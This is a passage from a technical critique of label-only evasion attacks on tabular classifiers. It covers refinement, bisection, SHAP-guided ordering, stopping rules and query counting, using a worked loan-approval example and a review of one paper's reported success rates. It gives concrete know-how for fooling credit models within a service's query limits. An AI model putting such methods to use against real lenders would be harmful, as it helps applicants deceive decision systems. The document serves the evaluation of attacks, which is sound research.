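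Outside security, several methods for producing counterfactual explanations restore the smallest changes first. These explanations account for a prediction by showing a similar record that gets a different prediction. In *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) search in growing spheres around the original record until they find one with another label. They then restore features to their original values, starting with the smallest change, with all features scaled to the same range. They call this a naive heuristic, based on the idea that the smallest changes may matter least. For one news article with 58 features, their final explanation changed only two.

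*Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic CounterFactuals (ONB-MACF)* (2024) uses the same order and restores a feature only if the class stays the same. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) does something similar in an image attack. It repeatedly uses gradients, which are similar to attributions, to find the pixels with little effect on the output and stops changing them.

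A label-only tester already knows both records, so it can order features by the size of the change without any queries. But this order depends on how the features are scaled. A change of one credit account may look small next to a change of €500 in income and still change the decision on the application.

### How far to move it

After k kept steps on one feature, the fraction of the original gap that remains is

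(1 − α)ᵏ

| Step size α | Gap left after 10 kept steps | Kept steps needed to close 99% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

Kazoom and colleagues use α = 0.1 and at most ten iterations. Even if all ten steps go to one feature, that feature keeps about a third of its change. If a record differs from the original in 20 features, at least ten of them don't move. With any α below 1, a numeric feature reaches its original value only if rounding takes it there, so refinement makes the changes smaller without reducing their number.

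Rounding can also stop whole-number features from moving. Moving from 3 credit accounts towards 4 with α = 0.1 gives 3.1, which rounds back to 3. The label holds because nothing has changed, so a program that checks only the label keeps the move and repeats it. At this step size, rounding cancels any step on a whole-number feature whose gap is below 5. The largest possible gap in the Balance Scale data is 4, so no feature could move. Kazoom and colleagues report successful attacks on that dataset with α = 0.1, so they presumably kept fractional values between steps or used some other rule.

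Kazoom and colleagues round a categorical feature to the nearest allowed value on the attribution scale. If the feature has only two values, any α below 0.5 leaves it unchanged.

A minimum step of one unit fixes the rounding stall for whole numbers. For a category, the only useful test is α = 1, which restores the original value. This is also a good first test for numeric features, because a single query shows whether the change is needed for the new label, given the current values of the other features. If it is, the tester can bisect between the current value, which gives the wanted label, and the original value, which doesn't.

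The table compares two methods. One moves a feature in fixed steps of 0.1 and stops at the first failure. The other tries restoring the feature fully, then makes five bisection queries. The comparison assumes that the label changes at most once between the feature's current and restored values.

| Part of the gap that can close | Fixed step: queries | Fixed step: gap closed | Restore, then bisect: queries | Restore, then bisect: gap closed |
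|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0% | 6 | 3.1% |
| 37% | 5 | 34.4% | 6 | 34.4% |
| 90% | 22 | 89.1% | 6 | 87.5% |
| 100% | 44 | 99% | 1 | 100% |

The fixed step needs fewer queries than bisection when a feature can hardly move, but bisection needs far fewer when most of the change was unnecessary, which is likely if the boundary record was built from another applicant's row.

If the label changes more than once along the way, bisection can miss a value closer to the original. DiCE, an open-source library for counterfactual explanations, offers both linear steps and binary search for restoring numeric features. InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.explainer_base* recommends binary search only for features that push the prediction steadily in one direction. It also limits the number of linear steps to prevent an infinite loop. DiCE computes a threshold for each column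 from the training data and restores only changes below it, starting with the column that has the largest threshold. The order is therefore the same for every record, and setting it requires no queries.

Attacks with more access to the model can adjust the step size as they run. CAPGD, the gradient-based attack that Djilani and colleagues use, does this at set checkpoints according to the model's loss. A tester who sees only labels can halve α after a failed move and try again, which soon amounts to bisection.

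Kazoom and colleagues tested several values of α on a random forest with five datasets and counted the iterations needed to reach a 100% success rate. Larger steps needed fewer iterations. At α = 0.3, Tic-Tac-Toe took fewer than three iterations, while the credit card approval data took more than seven.

These results can't guide the choice of α for refinement, because a run that begins at the boundary record has succeeded before its first step. Kazoom and colleagues also warn that a larger α may make the changes unrealistic. That concern is reasonable when an attack moves away from the original record, but in refinement a larger step brings the record closer to the original. The results are also inconsistent with their main results, where the same random forest, at α = 0.1 and with the ten-iteration limit, reached only 96.89% on Forest Cover Type and 95.92% on credit card approval. If the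 comparison includes α = 0.1, the runs on those two datasets must have continued past the limit or used other settings. For Tic-Tac-Toe, the meaning of α is unclear, since a cell can't move 30% of the way from x to o.

### When to stop

| Stopping rule | What it guarantees | How a premature stop shows |
|---|---|---|
| All features exhausted | No single move of the tested size keeps the label, if the tester has checked every feature since the last kept move | Another pass finds a move that works |
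| Distance at most ε | The record is within ε of the original | Final distances bunch just below ε |
| Too little improvement | The last move gained little | A larger step, or a different feature, gives a clear gain |
| Iteration cap | A limit on the number of steps | Many runs end at the cap with the distance still falling |
| Query cap | The test stays within its query budget | Some changed features remain untested |

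Only the first rule guarantees anything about whether the record could be improved, and that guarantee depends on what "exhausted" means. Suppose a classifier approves an application when its score, monthly income in hundreds of euros minus the loan in thousands, is at least 20. The original has an income of €2,900 and a loan of €12,000. The boundary record has €3,400 and €14,000, which gives exactly 20, so any reduction in income loses the approval. Putting the loan back to €12,000 keeps the approval and raises the score to 22, so the income can then fall to €3,200. Algorithm 2 allows each feature only one failure, so it would have ruled out income before the loan changed and missed this improvement, which a second pass would find.

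This situation is common because the boundary search stops just across the boundary, where even a small move in the wrong direction can lose the wanted label. Undoing a change that worked against that label, such as the larger loan here, makes room for other moves.

The algorithm by Laugel and colleagues stops even sooner, at the first restoration that loses the new label, and returns the record from just before it. If the smallest change is essential, the algorithm stops after one attempt and leaves every other change in place, including those that have no effect. Skipping the failed feature and continuing takes at most one more query for each remaining feature.

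The two threshold rules are easy to confuse because Kazoom and colleagues use ε for both. In their text, ε limits the distance from the original, and in Algorithm 2 it limits the improvement. A distance limit suits a tester who wants to know, for example, whether a change worth less than €200 of income can flip the decision. But if the boundary record already meets the limit, refinement doesn't run, and the reported distance may be much larger than necessary.

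An improvement limit is riskier with a fixed α. Each kept step on a feature gains less than the one before because the remaining gap is smaller, so the gain can drop below the limit while the feature could still move a long way. A step that rounds back to the same whole number gains nothing and ends the run. The tester should apply the limit to a full pass over the features, not to a single step.

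Readers can't tell how much an iteration cap affected the result unless the tester also reports how often runs reached it. In Kazoom and colleagues' results, the average number of iterations on Forest Cover Type and on credit card approval was exactly 10 for seven of the eight models. The cap was 10, so every run behind those averages must have used all ten iterations, and it is unclear what longer runs would have found.

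A query cap is the fairest stopping rule for comparing attacks, as long as attribution queries count toward it. Feature order also matters most under a query cap, because the attack may stop before it changes features late in the order.

### Why the result is at best locally minimal

Kazoom and colleagues state that their attack returns a record that is "locally minimal under greedy refinement". For the loop described in their text, this can be true only for single moves of size α, because a smaller move might succeed where one of size α failed. In a tree ensemble, a larger move might also succeed, because the label can change back further along. The claim is false for Algorithm 2, which stops at its first successful move without checking whether another would work.

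In *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish minimal records from optimal ones. A changed record is minimal if restoring any of its changed features, alone or in combination, loses the new label. It is optimal if no record with the new label has fewer changed features. Every optimal record is minimal, but a minimal record may not be optimal. In the example with problems A to E, the record that differs in B and D is minimal but not optimal, because changing A alone would have been enough to get the new label.

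Testing one feature at a time is enough to find a minimal record if the model is monotone, meaning that raising a given feature can only help the applicant or can only hurt. Undoing several helpful changes then hurts the applicant at least as much as undoing one of them. So if undoing any one change loses the label, undoing several together does too.

Other models can require features to move together. Take a classifier that has learned the Balance Scale rule perfectly, and a targeted test that aims for "balanced":

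| Record | Left weight × distance | Right weight × distance | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 4 = 4 | right |
| Boundary record | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | balanced |
| Left weight restored | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | right |
| Right weight restored | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 | left |
| Right distance restored | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 | right |
| Both weights restored | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | balanced |

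Restoring any one feature alone fails, so refinement stops with three features changed. Restoring both weights at once keeps the scale balanced and leaves only one feature changed. A different order or step size can't help, because each feature is only one unit from its original value.

Finding an optimal record can take many more queries. The obvious method tries every change of one feature, then every pair, then every set of three. With 20 yes-or-no features and an optimal record three changes away, this can take 1,350 queries. In general, the number of queries grows roughly as d, the number of features, raised to the power of the number of changes needed. For monotone models, Blanc and colleagues give a method that replaces d in this power with the model's sensitivity and adds only a factor of log d. Sensitivity is the largest number of features that could each flip the label on their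 own at any one record. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. When many features can each flip the label, even the best method may need too many queries for a practical test.

A tester can still improve on a single pass at a moderate cost:

1. Try to restore each changed feature completely, and keep every restoration that holds the label.
2. Bisect each numeric feature that is still changed, rounding and recomputing dependent columns before each query.
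3. Repeat both steps until a full pass produces no kept move.
4. If queries remain, try restoring the remaining features in pairs.

One round of step 4 takes at most 10 queries when five changed features are left, and at most 190 when 20 are left. Testing pairs would solve the Balance Scale example but not the one with problems A to E, where the tester has to change A while restoring B and D. Lowd and Meek's early algorithm included a swap of this kind, replacing two changes with one. Running refinement from several boundary records, or in two different orders from the same one, may also find a closer record. If the budget runs out before a full pass has failed, the tester should report the result as the closest record found, not as locally minimal.

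## A complete run on a small loan model, with the queries counted

The loan model in this example has three features, all whole numbers: monthly income in hundreds of euros, debt in thousands of euros, and years at the current address. It approves an application when

2 × income − 3 × debt + years ≥ 60

The tester sees only "approve" or "refuse". The tables below also give the score, so that the answers are easy to check.

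The original record, (40, 20, 5), represents an applicant who earns €4,000 a month, owes €20,000 and has lived at the same address for five years. The reference record is (72, 4, 21). The distance between two records is the sum of the absolute differences between their features, where one unit is €100 of monthly income, €1,000 of debt or one year at the same address.

### Starting labels and bisection

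| Query | Record | Score | Answer | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (40, 20, 5) | 25 | refuse | Original |
| 2 | (72, 4, 21) | 153 | approve | Reference |
| 3 | (56, 12, 13) | 89 | approve | Replaces the approved end |
| 4 | (48, 16, 9) | 57 | refuse | Replaces the refused end |
| 5 | (52, 14, 11) | 73 | approve | Replaces the approved end |
| 6 | (50, 15, 10) | 65 | approve | Boundary record |

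The tolerance is 1/16 of the path, so bisection stops after four halvings. A fifth would land on (49, 15.5, 9.5) and need rounding. The boundary record is 20 units from the original, compared with 64 for the reference.

### Refinement with full steps

Refinement starts with the feature that has the largest contribution. In a linear model with the original as baseline, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its change. Income contributes 2 × 10 = 20 points, debt contributes 3 × 5 = 15, and years contributes 5. For now, we assume the tester knows this order without making any queries.

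With α = 1, each move restores one feature completely:

| Query | Record | Score | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (40, 15, 10) | 45 | refuse | Undo income |
| 8 | (50, 20, 10) | 50 | refuse | Undo debt |
| 9 | (50, 15, 5) | 60 | approve | Keep years |

After nine queries, the tester has (50, 15, 5), which differs from the original in two features, by a total of 15 units. Its score is exactly 60, so moving either feature back toward its original value would lead to a refusal. The tester can't see the score but could confirm this with two more queries, since (49, 15, 5) and (50, 16, 5) both get "refuse".

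The ranking made no difference here, because restoring income or debt fails whether or not the years are already back at 5. All six possible orders therefore end at the same record after three queries.

A validity rule would have helped more. An applicant can't gain five years at an address by editing a form, so a lender might treat that column as fixed. The reference would then be (72, 4, 5), which the model also approves, and the same four bisection steps would lead directly to (50, 15, 5). The tester would have the final record after six queries instead of nine.

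### Refinement with small steps

No gap here is larger than 10, so with α = 0.1 every step is the minimum of one unit. The program sets a feature aside after its first failure.

| Query | Record | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (49, 15, 10) | 63 | approve |
| 8 | (48, 15, 10) | 61 | approve |
| 9 | (47, 15, 10) | 59 | refuse |
| 10 | (48, 16, 10) | 58 | refuse |
| 11 | (48, 15, 9) | 60 | approve |
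| 12 | (48, 15, 8) | 59 | refuse |

This run takes six refinement queries, twice as many as the run with full steps. It ends at (48, 15, 9), with three features changed by 17 units. The full-step run ends closer to the original input.

This run ended farther from the original record than necessary because of the order in which it refined the features. The boundary record scores 65, and refinement can lower that by at most 5 points. Each unit moved back lowers the score by 2 points for income, 3 for debt and 1 for years. Using all 5 points on years would bring the record five units closer to the original, but this run used 4 of them on income, which brought it only two units closer. If the tester starts with the feature that has the smallest contribution instead, refinement in small steps reaches (50, 15, 5) in seven queries.

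That conclusion depends on how distance is measured. If each unit of change is weighted by how much it moves the score, (48, 15, 9) and (50, 15, 5) are both at distance 35 from the original. No approved record can be closer, because the original is 35 points short of approval.

### The smaller change that both runs miss

The smallest total change is 12 units. One unit of debt is worth 3 points, more than a unit of anything else, so 11 units can add at most 33 of the 35 points needed. Cutting debt from 20 to 8 adds 36 and gets the application approved with a single feature changed. (Cutting debt by 11 and raising income by 1 also takes 12 units.)

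Neither run could have found this record, because refinement only moves features back towards the original. Debt was 15 in the boundary record, so refinement could raise it but never lower it to 8. The choice of reference had ruled the record out before refinement began, since on the line to (72, 4, 21) income rises by two units for every unit that debt falls.

A different set of starting points does find it. The tester copies one feature at a time from the reference into the original:

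- (72, 20, 5) gets "approve", and five bisection queries reduce the income to 58, a change of 18 units.
- (40, 4, 5) gets "approve", and four bisection queries bring the debt to 8, a change of 12 units.
- (40, 20, 21) gets "refuse", so years alone are not enough.

Including the query for the original, the total is 13 queries. The method works here because changing one feature is enough for this applicant. For an applicant who needs two changes at once, all three starting points could fail.

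### Paying for the attribution weights

So far the order was free. To get Shapley values from labels, the tester needs an answer for each of the eight mixes of the original and the boundary record, with "approve" again counted as 1:

| Features from the boundary record | Record | Score | Label | New query? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (40, 20, 5) | 25 | 0 | No |
| Income | (50, 20, 5) | 45 | 0 | Yes |
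| Debt | (40, 15, 5) | 40 | 0 | Yes |
| Years | (40, 20, 10) | 30 | 0 | Yes |
| Income, debt | (50, 15, 5) | 60 | 1 | Yes |
| Income, years | (50, 20, 10) | 50 | 0 | Yes |
| Debt, years | (40, 15, 10) | 45 | 0 | Yes |
| All three | (50, 15, 10) | 65 | 1 | No |

The model approves only the mixes that contain both the higher income and the lower debt. Adding each of those features flips the decision to approval in half of all orders, so the Shapley values are 1/2 for income, 1/2 for debt and 0 for years. Since income and debt tie, the tester has to choose between them.

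Computing the values takes six new queries. Three of them submit the same records as refinement with α = 1, so a program that stores the model's answers needs no more queries for refinement. The run uses 12 queries with attribution and 9 without, and both versions end at (50, 15, 5).

The same overlap occurs with any model. Computing exact Shapley values from labels requires the label of every mix of the two records, and refinement with α = 1 queries only those mixes. Once the tester has the labels, they can read the best mix from the table without a ranking. Exact Shapley values can therefore save queries only when α is less than 1.

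With α = 0.1, however, none of the six refinement queries is a mix of the two records, so the run takes 18 queries with attribution. The loop that Kazoom and colleagues describe takes even more, because it needs new weights after every kept move. Here the first two kept moves each require three new mixes, which brings the total to 24. The third requires none, because only one feature is left to try. The extra queries don't help, because at (49, 15, 10) restoring any one of the three features loses the approval, so each gets a weight of 1/3.

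| Run | Starting labels | Bisection | Attribution | Refinement | Total | Units changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, order given | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| α = 1, weights from labels | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 new | 12 | 15 |
| α = 0.1, order given | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| α = 0.1, weights computed once | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 17 |
| α = 0.1, weights after kept moves | 2 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 24 | 17 |
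| One feature at a time | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 12 |

This example shows that attribution queries are easy to leave out of the count, and that leaving them out can halve the reported total. One linear model with three features is too little evidence to judge whether attribution is generally worth the queries it uses.

### A budget for other tables

For any table, the number of queries per record is

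Q = 2 + E + B + A + R

- The 2 covers the labels of the original and the reference.
- E is expansion, meaning any extra queries the tester spends before finding a record with the wanted class. It is 0 if the first candidate from the files works.
- B is bisection, ⌈log₂(1/τ)⌉ queries when τ is a fraction of the path.
- A is attribution.
- R is refinement. It is at most K × d, where d is the number of features that differ and K is the largest number of moves the tester allows per feature.

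The tester can subtract any query whose answer the program has already stored. In the loan run with α = 1, E is 0, B is 4, A is 6 and R is 3, and subtracting three repeated queries leaves 12.

Suppose 20 features differ and τ is 1/50. Without attribution, one pass of full restorations takes at most 2 + 0 + 6 + 0 + 20 = 28 queries. If the tester also uses five bisection queries on every feature that can't be fully restored, K is 6 and the maximum rises to 128 queries.

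Attribution grows much faster than the other terms. Exact Shapley values from labels need

A = 2^d − 2

new queries, which is 30 for 5 features, 1,022 for 10 and 1,048,574 for 20.

### What KernelSHAP's default costs

Most testers would sample the mixes instead. The documentation for SHAP's KernelExplainer gives the default sample size as

2 × features + 2,048

For 20 features that is 2,088. This setting equals the number of queries per prediction only if the background dataset, which supplies the baseline values, has a single row, although the documentation describes it as the number of times to "re-evaluate the model" for each prediction. According to *Kernel SHAP*, the manual page for the R package kernelshap, the number of predictions is mixes times background rows, and a typical background has 50 to 500 rows.

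| Background rows | Queries to explain one record with 20 features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,088 |
| 50 | 104,400 |
| 100 | 208,800 |
| 500 | 1,044,000 |

With 500 rows, the sampled estimate uses about as many queries as the exact calculation with the original as the only background row. Sankaran (2026) estimates in the lecture notes *SHAP Computation* that calculating exact values for 100 records with 10 features and 100 background rows takes about 10 million evaluations, or roughly three hours at a millisecond each.

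Even the row of the table with the fewest queries has far more than the 28 or 128 that everything else takes. A tester can lower the sample size, but the weights will be noisier. (With 11 features or fewer, there are fewer distinct mixes than the default sample size.) The R package kernelshap starts with the mixes that switch exactly one feature or all but one, which takes 40 queries for 20 features and one background row. Half of these are records that a first pass of full restorations would also submit. A ranking based on these mixes alone would be rough, because for 20 features the KernelSHAP formula gives them about 30% of the weight in the regression, although according to kernelshap they carry at least 75%.

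Labels allow another shortcut when every change in the boundary record helps the applicant, as in the loan example. Sankaran describes estimating Shapley values from random orders of the features. If the tester follows one of these orders and switches each feature from its original value to its boundary value, the answer changes from "refuse" to "approve" exactly once. With 20 features, bisecting the order finds the feature that causes the change in at most five queries. The share of orders in which a feature causes the change estimates its Shapley value. Fifty orders give a standard error of no more than about 0.07 and take at most 250 queries, which is an eighth of KernelSHAP's default but about twice the larger refinement budget.

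### Iterations are not queries

Papers and software often report iterations, and one iteration can mean anything from a single query to thousands.

| Attack | What happens in one iteration | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement, fixed order | One move and one check | 1 |
| Refinement, new weights each time | The same, plus attribution | 1 + A |
| Boundary Attack, library defaults | Up to 25 trials of 20 records | Up to 500 per set of trials |
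| HopSkipJump, iteration 1 | Bisection, 100 trial moves, step-size search | Just over 100 |
| HopSkipJump, iteration 50 | The same with 707 trial moves | Just over 700 |

The Boundary Attack figures come from the documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used open-source library of attacks. The HopSkipJump figures follow from Chen and colleagues' rule of 100√t trial moves in iteration t. The last iteration therefore uses about seven times as many queries as the first, and halving the number of iterations cuts the total by well over half.

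Kazoom and colleagues infer from the average number of iterations that their attack needs few queries. For a random forest on Tic-Tac-Toe, that average is 3.56. If each iteration uses one query, the attack needs about four queries per board. If all nine cells differ and the attack computes exact Shapley values from labels in each iteration, each iteration uses 511 queries with one background row, and the average is about 1,800 queries per board. With 100 background rows, it is about 180,000. The iteration count is the same in all three cases, so readers can't work out the query count from it. All three totals exclude the expansion and bisection queries, which come before the first refinement step.

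Software settings can mislead in the same way. In the notes to their HopSkipJump code, Chen and colleagues warn that its "maximum number of evaluations" limits the gradient estimate within one iteration, not the whole attack. They tell anyone comparing attacks to add their own counter. In *Number of times model was queried by black-box evasion attacks*, amir1m, a user of the toolbox, asked how to get the total for these two attacks. A maintainer replied that the attacks had no such counter and suggested wrapping the model's prediction function in one.

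The wrapper has to add the number of rows in each call to its total, because one call can contain hundreds of records. Every other program, including the attribution library, should call the model through the wrapper, or the total will leave out the part of the run that uses the most queries. HEART (2024), an extension of the toolbox, adds a counter to HopSkipJump and also records the query at which each successful record appeared. This is useful because the first changed label may come thousands of queries before the attack stops.

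### Measured counts on tables

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) reports query counts for the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump on three tables. Hate describes Twitter users whom annotators marked as hateful or not, ICU describes intensive-care patients, and VideoTQ describes video broadcasts. Both attacks were run against four tree ensembles for each table, with no limit on queries. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest of the four ensembles' average query counts.

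| | VideoTQ | ICU | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable features | 9 | 45 | 109 |
| Boundary Attack: queries per record | 57,628–60,173 | 902–3,532 | 275–310 |
| Boundary Attack: success rate | 66–83% | 99–100% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump: queries per record | 16,311–118,374 | 119,231–121,633 | 120,243–120,361 |
| HopSkipJump: success rate | 50–68% | 98–99% | 100% |

HopSkipJump's query total on Hate and ICU comes mostly from its settings. Itzhakev and colleagues ran 50 iterations and started with 500 trial moves instead of the usual 100. Summing 500√t from t = 1 to 50 gives about 119,500 queries, within 2% of every average for those two tables. On Hate, the remaining 750 or so queries come to 15 per iteration. That is plausible for a short step-size search and one bisection, which takes 11 queries for 115 features at the tolerance Chen and colleagues use. Starting with the usual 100 trial moves,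 50 iterations would have used about 25,000 queries.

These figures do not measure how hard the models were to fool, because HopSkipJump starts from a record that already has the wrong label and uses its allowed queries to move closer to the original record. On VideoTQ the stated limit was 1,000 iterations, which would allow about 8.7 million queries, so the runs must have ended early or used other settings.

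The Boundary Attack's query counts vary by a factor of about 200. Its limit was 3,000 iterations with 20 trials each, or 60,000 queries at one query per trial. The averages on VideoTQ are close to that, so most of those runs probably reached the limit. On Hate, 300 queries would be only about 15 iterations, and the resulting records were poor. Both it and HopSkipJump typically changed around 103 of the 109 editable features, and an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, flagged every one of the Boundary Attack's successful records. Success rate and query count alone would misleadingly suggest that the Boundary Attack was 400 times as efficient as HopSkipJump on this table.

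For comparison, the budget formula gives the most queries the two-stage attack could use on tables of these sizes. It assumes a reference from the files, six bisection queries, and one refinement pass with up to six queries per feature. The weights come from labels, with the original as the only background row. They are calculated exactly for 9 features and with KernelSHAP's default settings for the others.

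| Features that differ | Without attribution | With attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 62 | 572 |
| 45 | 278 | 2,416 |
| 109 | 662 | 2,928 |

These are calculated limits for a single pass, not measured results, and they don't indicate how close the final record would be to the original. HopSkipJump might well find a closer record with its 120,000 queries.

Itzhakev and colleagues also tested attacks that need just one query. The attacker trains a surrogate on their own data, uses it to build the changed record, and submits only the result. Training the surrogate takes thousands of labelled rows from the same distribution. On ICU, these attacks succeeded on 8% to 49% of records, compared with at least 98% for attacks that query the model repeatedly.

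Those experiments also tested feature rankings that required no queries to the target. Some versions of the attack ranked features by SHAP values from other models trained on the attacker's data, and one version chose features at random. On Hate, the ranked versions succeeded on 20% to 86% of records and the random version on 3% to 14%. On VideoTQ, every version succeeded on about half. On some tables, then, a tester with enough data may get a useful order without the queries in A. However, this was a gradient attack on a neural-network surrogate, and the same order might not help refinement.

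### What a service might tolerate

At one millisecond per query, a model owner needs about two minutes to run 120,000 queries for one record and about 33 hours for 1,000 records, which is inconvenient but possible. Chen and colleagues stopped at 25,000 queries per image, which they called the setting of practical interest. The HopSkipJump runs on Hate used almost five times as many per record.

An outsider has to work within the limits of the service. Suppose the lender's website lets each person request ten decisions a day:

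| Run | Queries | Time at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| Loan example, α = 1, order given | 9 | 1 day |
| Loan example, weights from labels | 12 | 2 days |
| 20 features, full restorations, no attribution | 28 | 3 days |
| The same with KernelSHAP's default and one background row | 2,116 | 7 months |
| HopSkipJump as measured on Hate | 120,000 | 33 years |

With 20 features, attribution lengthens the attack from a few days to most of a year. An attacker with many accounts could go faster, and some services allow far more than ten requests. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) notes that Facebook users could upload 1,000 images to an album at once.

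Debenedetti and colleagues argue that queries flagged by a security system are much worse for an attacker than other queries, because they can lead to throttling or a suspended account. They recommend reporting the number of flagged queries alongside the total. For the lender, the closest equivalent of a flagged query is a refusal. The nine-query run gets four refusals, and the 12-query version with attribution gets seven, because all three additional mixes are refused.

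## Judging a reported success rate

The success rate is the share of attacked records whose label changed as intended in a test. Kazoom and colleagues attacked eight models on each of five public datasets, with α = 0.1 and at most ten iterations. The lowest of their 40 success rates was 95.4%. These rates are the main evidence for the SHAP-guided attack, but a high rate can mean very little unless the reader knows how far the records moved and what counted as success.

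### Forty success rates

Five of the models are standard choices for tables: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and CatBoost. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained to classify small tables. The last two are versions of the language model RoBERTa, only one of which was fine-tuned for the task.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy before attack | Success rate | Average iterations |
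|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Forest Cover Type | 80.54% | 95.37% | 10 |
| XGBoost | Forest Cover Type | 82.47% | 96.42% | 10 |
| Logistic regression | Credit card approval | 74.81% | 97.43% | 10 |
| CatBoost | Titanic | 80.17% | 100% | 6.85 |
| Decision tree | Balance Scale | 75.59% | 100% | 3.27 |
| TabPFN | Balance Scale | 74.89% | 100% | 7.56 |
| Random forest | Tic-Tac-Toe | 76.58% | 100% | 3.56 |
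| RoBERTa, not fine-tuned | Tic-Tac-Toe | 22.49% | 100% | 3.77 |

Every model reached 100% on Titanic, Balance Scale and Tic-Tac-Toe. On the other two datasets, RoBERTa without fine-tuning also reached 100%, and the remaining seven models ranged from 95.37% to 97.61%.

Kazoom and colleagues write that the attack needs 3 to 8 iterations, but this is true only of the 26 combinations with a 100% success rate, where the averages run from 3.27 to 7.56. In the other 14, the average is exactly 10, the maximum. It is hard to believe that every run in those 14 needed all ten iterations, especially since the paper also plots the random forest's success rate rising from one iteration to the next.

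A likelier explanation is that the column gives the number of rounds until the last record in the test set changed its label. A set with even one failure would then always get 10, and a set with none could get a lower number, which fits all 40 combinations. It also fits the random forest on Tic-Tac-Toe, whose success rate Kazoom and colleagues say reached 100% in fewer than four iterations. If every board had changed its label by the third iteration, the average over boards could not be 3.56. If this explanation is right, the fractions would have to come from averaging repeated runs, which the paper doesn't describe, and the column would not measure the effort per record.

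### What the rates establish

Some of the models were inaccurate before any attack. RoBERTa without fine-tuning classified only 22% to 53% of rows correctly. Its accuracy was 30% on Titanic and 22% on Tic-Tac-Toe, which is worse than random guessing because each dataset has two classes. *TabAttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks on tabular models, considers further testing unnecessary when accuracy is below about 60%, because such a model may be easy to fool without any attack. All five accuracies for this version of RoBERTa are below that threshold.

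By Kazoom and colleagues' definition, a row that the model already gets wrong is a success at distance zero. They don't say whether they attacked such rows. If they did, all the failures were rows that the model had originally classified correctly, and the success rate on those rows alone is

1 − (1 − s) / a

where s is the reported success rate and a is the accuracy before the attack. For TabPFN on Forest Cover Type, this gives 1 − 0.0463/0.8054, or 94.3%. No combination falls below 94%, so free successes can't explain the high rates for the better models. For RoBERTa on Tic-Tac-Toe, however, more than three quarters of the successes would be boards that the attack didn't need to change.

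One of the paper's examples is a row that the random forest misclassifies before the attack begins. The row describes a scale with a weight of 1 at distance 3 on the left and a weight of 1 at distance 4 on the right, which tips right. The random forest gives "balanced" a probability of 0.667, "left" 0.267 and "right" 0.067.

The same illustration divides each of these probabilities into SHAP contributions. A label coded as 0 or 1 could not have produced a number like 0.667, so computing at least these SHAP values required more than labels. If the attack used the same values, it wasn't a label-only attack.

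The largest omission from the results is the size of the changes, since the paper reports neither distances nor the number of features changed. The results table also lacks the column for accuracy after the attack that its caption mentions. Without distances, a 100% success rate is weak evidence that the attack works, because replacing an input with any row the classifier already assigns to another class would count as a success.

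The results probably don't test refinement either, since runs from boundary records would start at a 100% success rate. The reported rate rises over ten iterations and sometimes stops at 95%, which fits an attack that moves outwards from the original record.

Several other figures are missing:

- **Queries.** The paper gives no query totals, with or without attribution.
- **Invalid records.** Kazoom and colleagues say that they project each edit into the valid set but don't report how many final records obey its rules. Silva and colleagues note that evaluations often score invalid records as successes. On Tic-Tac-Toe, every one-cell edit gives an illegal board.
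- **True classes.** On Balance Scale, a one-unit edit can change the correct answer. Kazoom and colleagues mention as a limitation that they rely only on the target model, and they suggest adding a separate model as a judge.
- **Feature order.** The paper has no run with a random order to compare with the SHAP ranking.

The comparison with earlier attacks has a different problem. On credit card approval, Kazoom and colleagues set their results beside those of a black-box attack that Agarwal and Ratha published in 2021. Only logistic regression and decision trees appear in both sets:

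| Model | Earlier attack: accuracy before | Earlier attack: success | Kazoom and colleagues: accuracy before | Kazoom and colleagues: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.39% | 59.54% | 74.81% | 97.43% |
| Decision tree | 84.97% | 32.37% | 76.94% | 95.73% |

The increases are large, but the two groups attacked different trained models, and the newer ones were 8 to 10 points less accurate before the attack. The comparison also omits the distances between original and altered inputs, so the newer attack may have made larger changes. The remaining earlier results are for other kinds of model, and some are from attacks with full access to a neural network. Running HopSkipJump on the same eight models, with the same validity rules and query budget, would have been much more informative.

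### Checks on Balance Scale

Balance Scale has only four features, each a whole number from 1 to 5, so a reader can check the results against the printed method by hand.

The first check is whether the reported number of iterations is possible. Algorithm 2 stops at its first success and marks a feature as saturated after one failed move, so its loop should run at most four times on Balance Scale, which has four features. Six of the eight averages reported for that dataset are higher, from 4.82 for logistic regression to 7.56 for TabPFN. The limit of four assumes that the algorithm never picks a saturated feature again. The pseudocode doesn't state that rule, but marking features would serve no purpose without it.

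The second check concerns the step size. A 10% step changes a feature in this dataset by at most 0.4, and rounding removes that change. The attack should therefore fail on every row the model had classified correctly, but the reported success rate is 100%.

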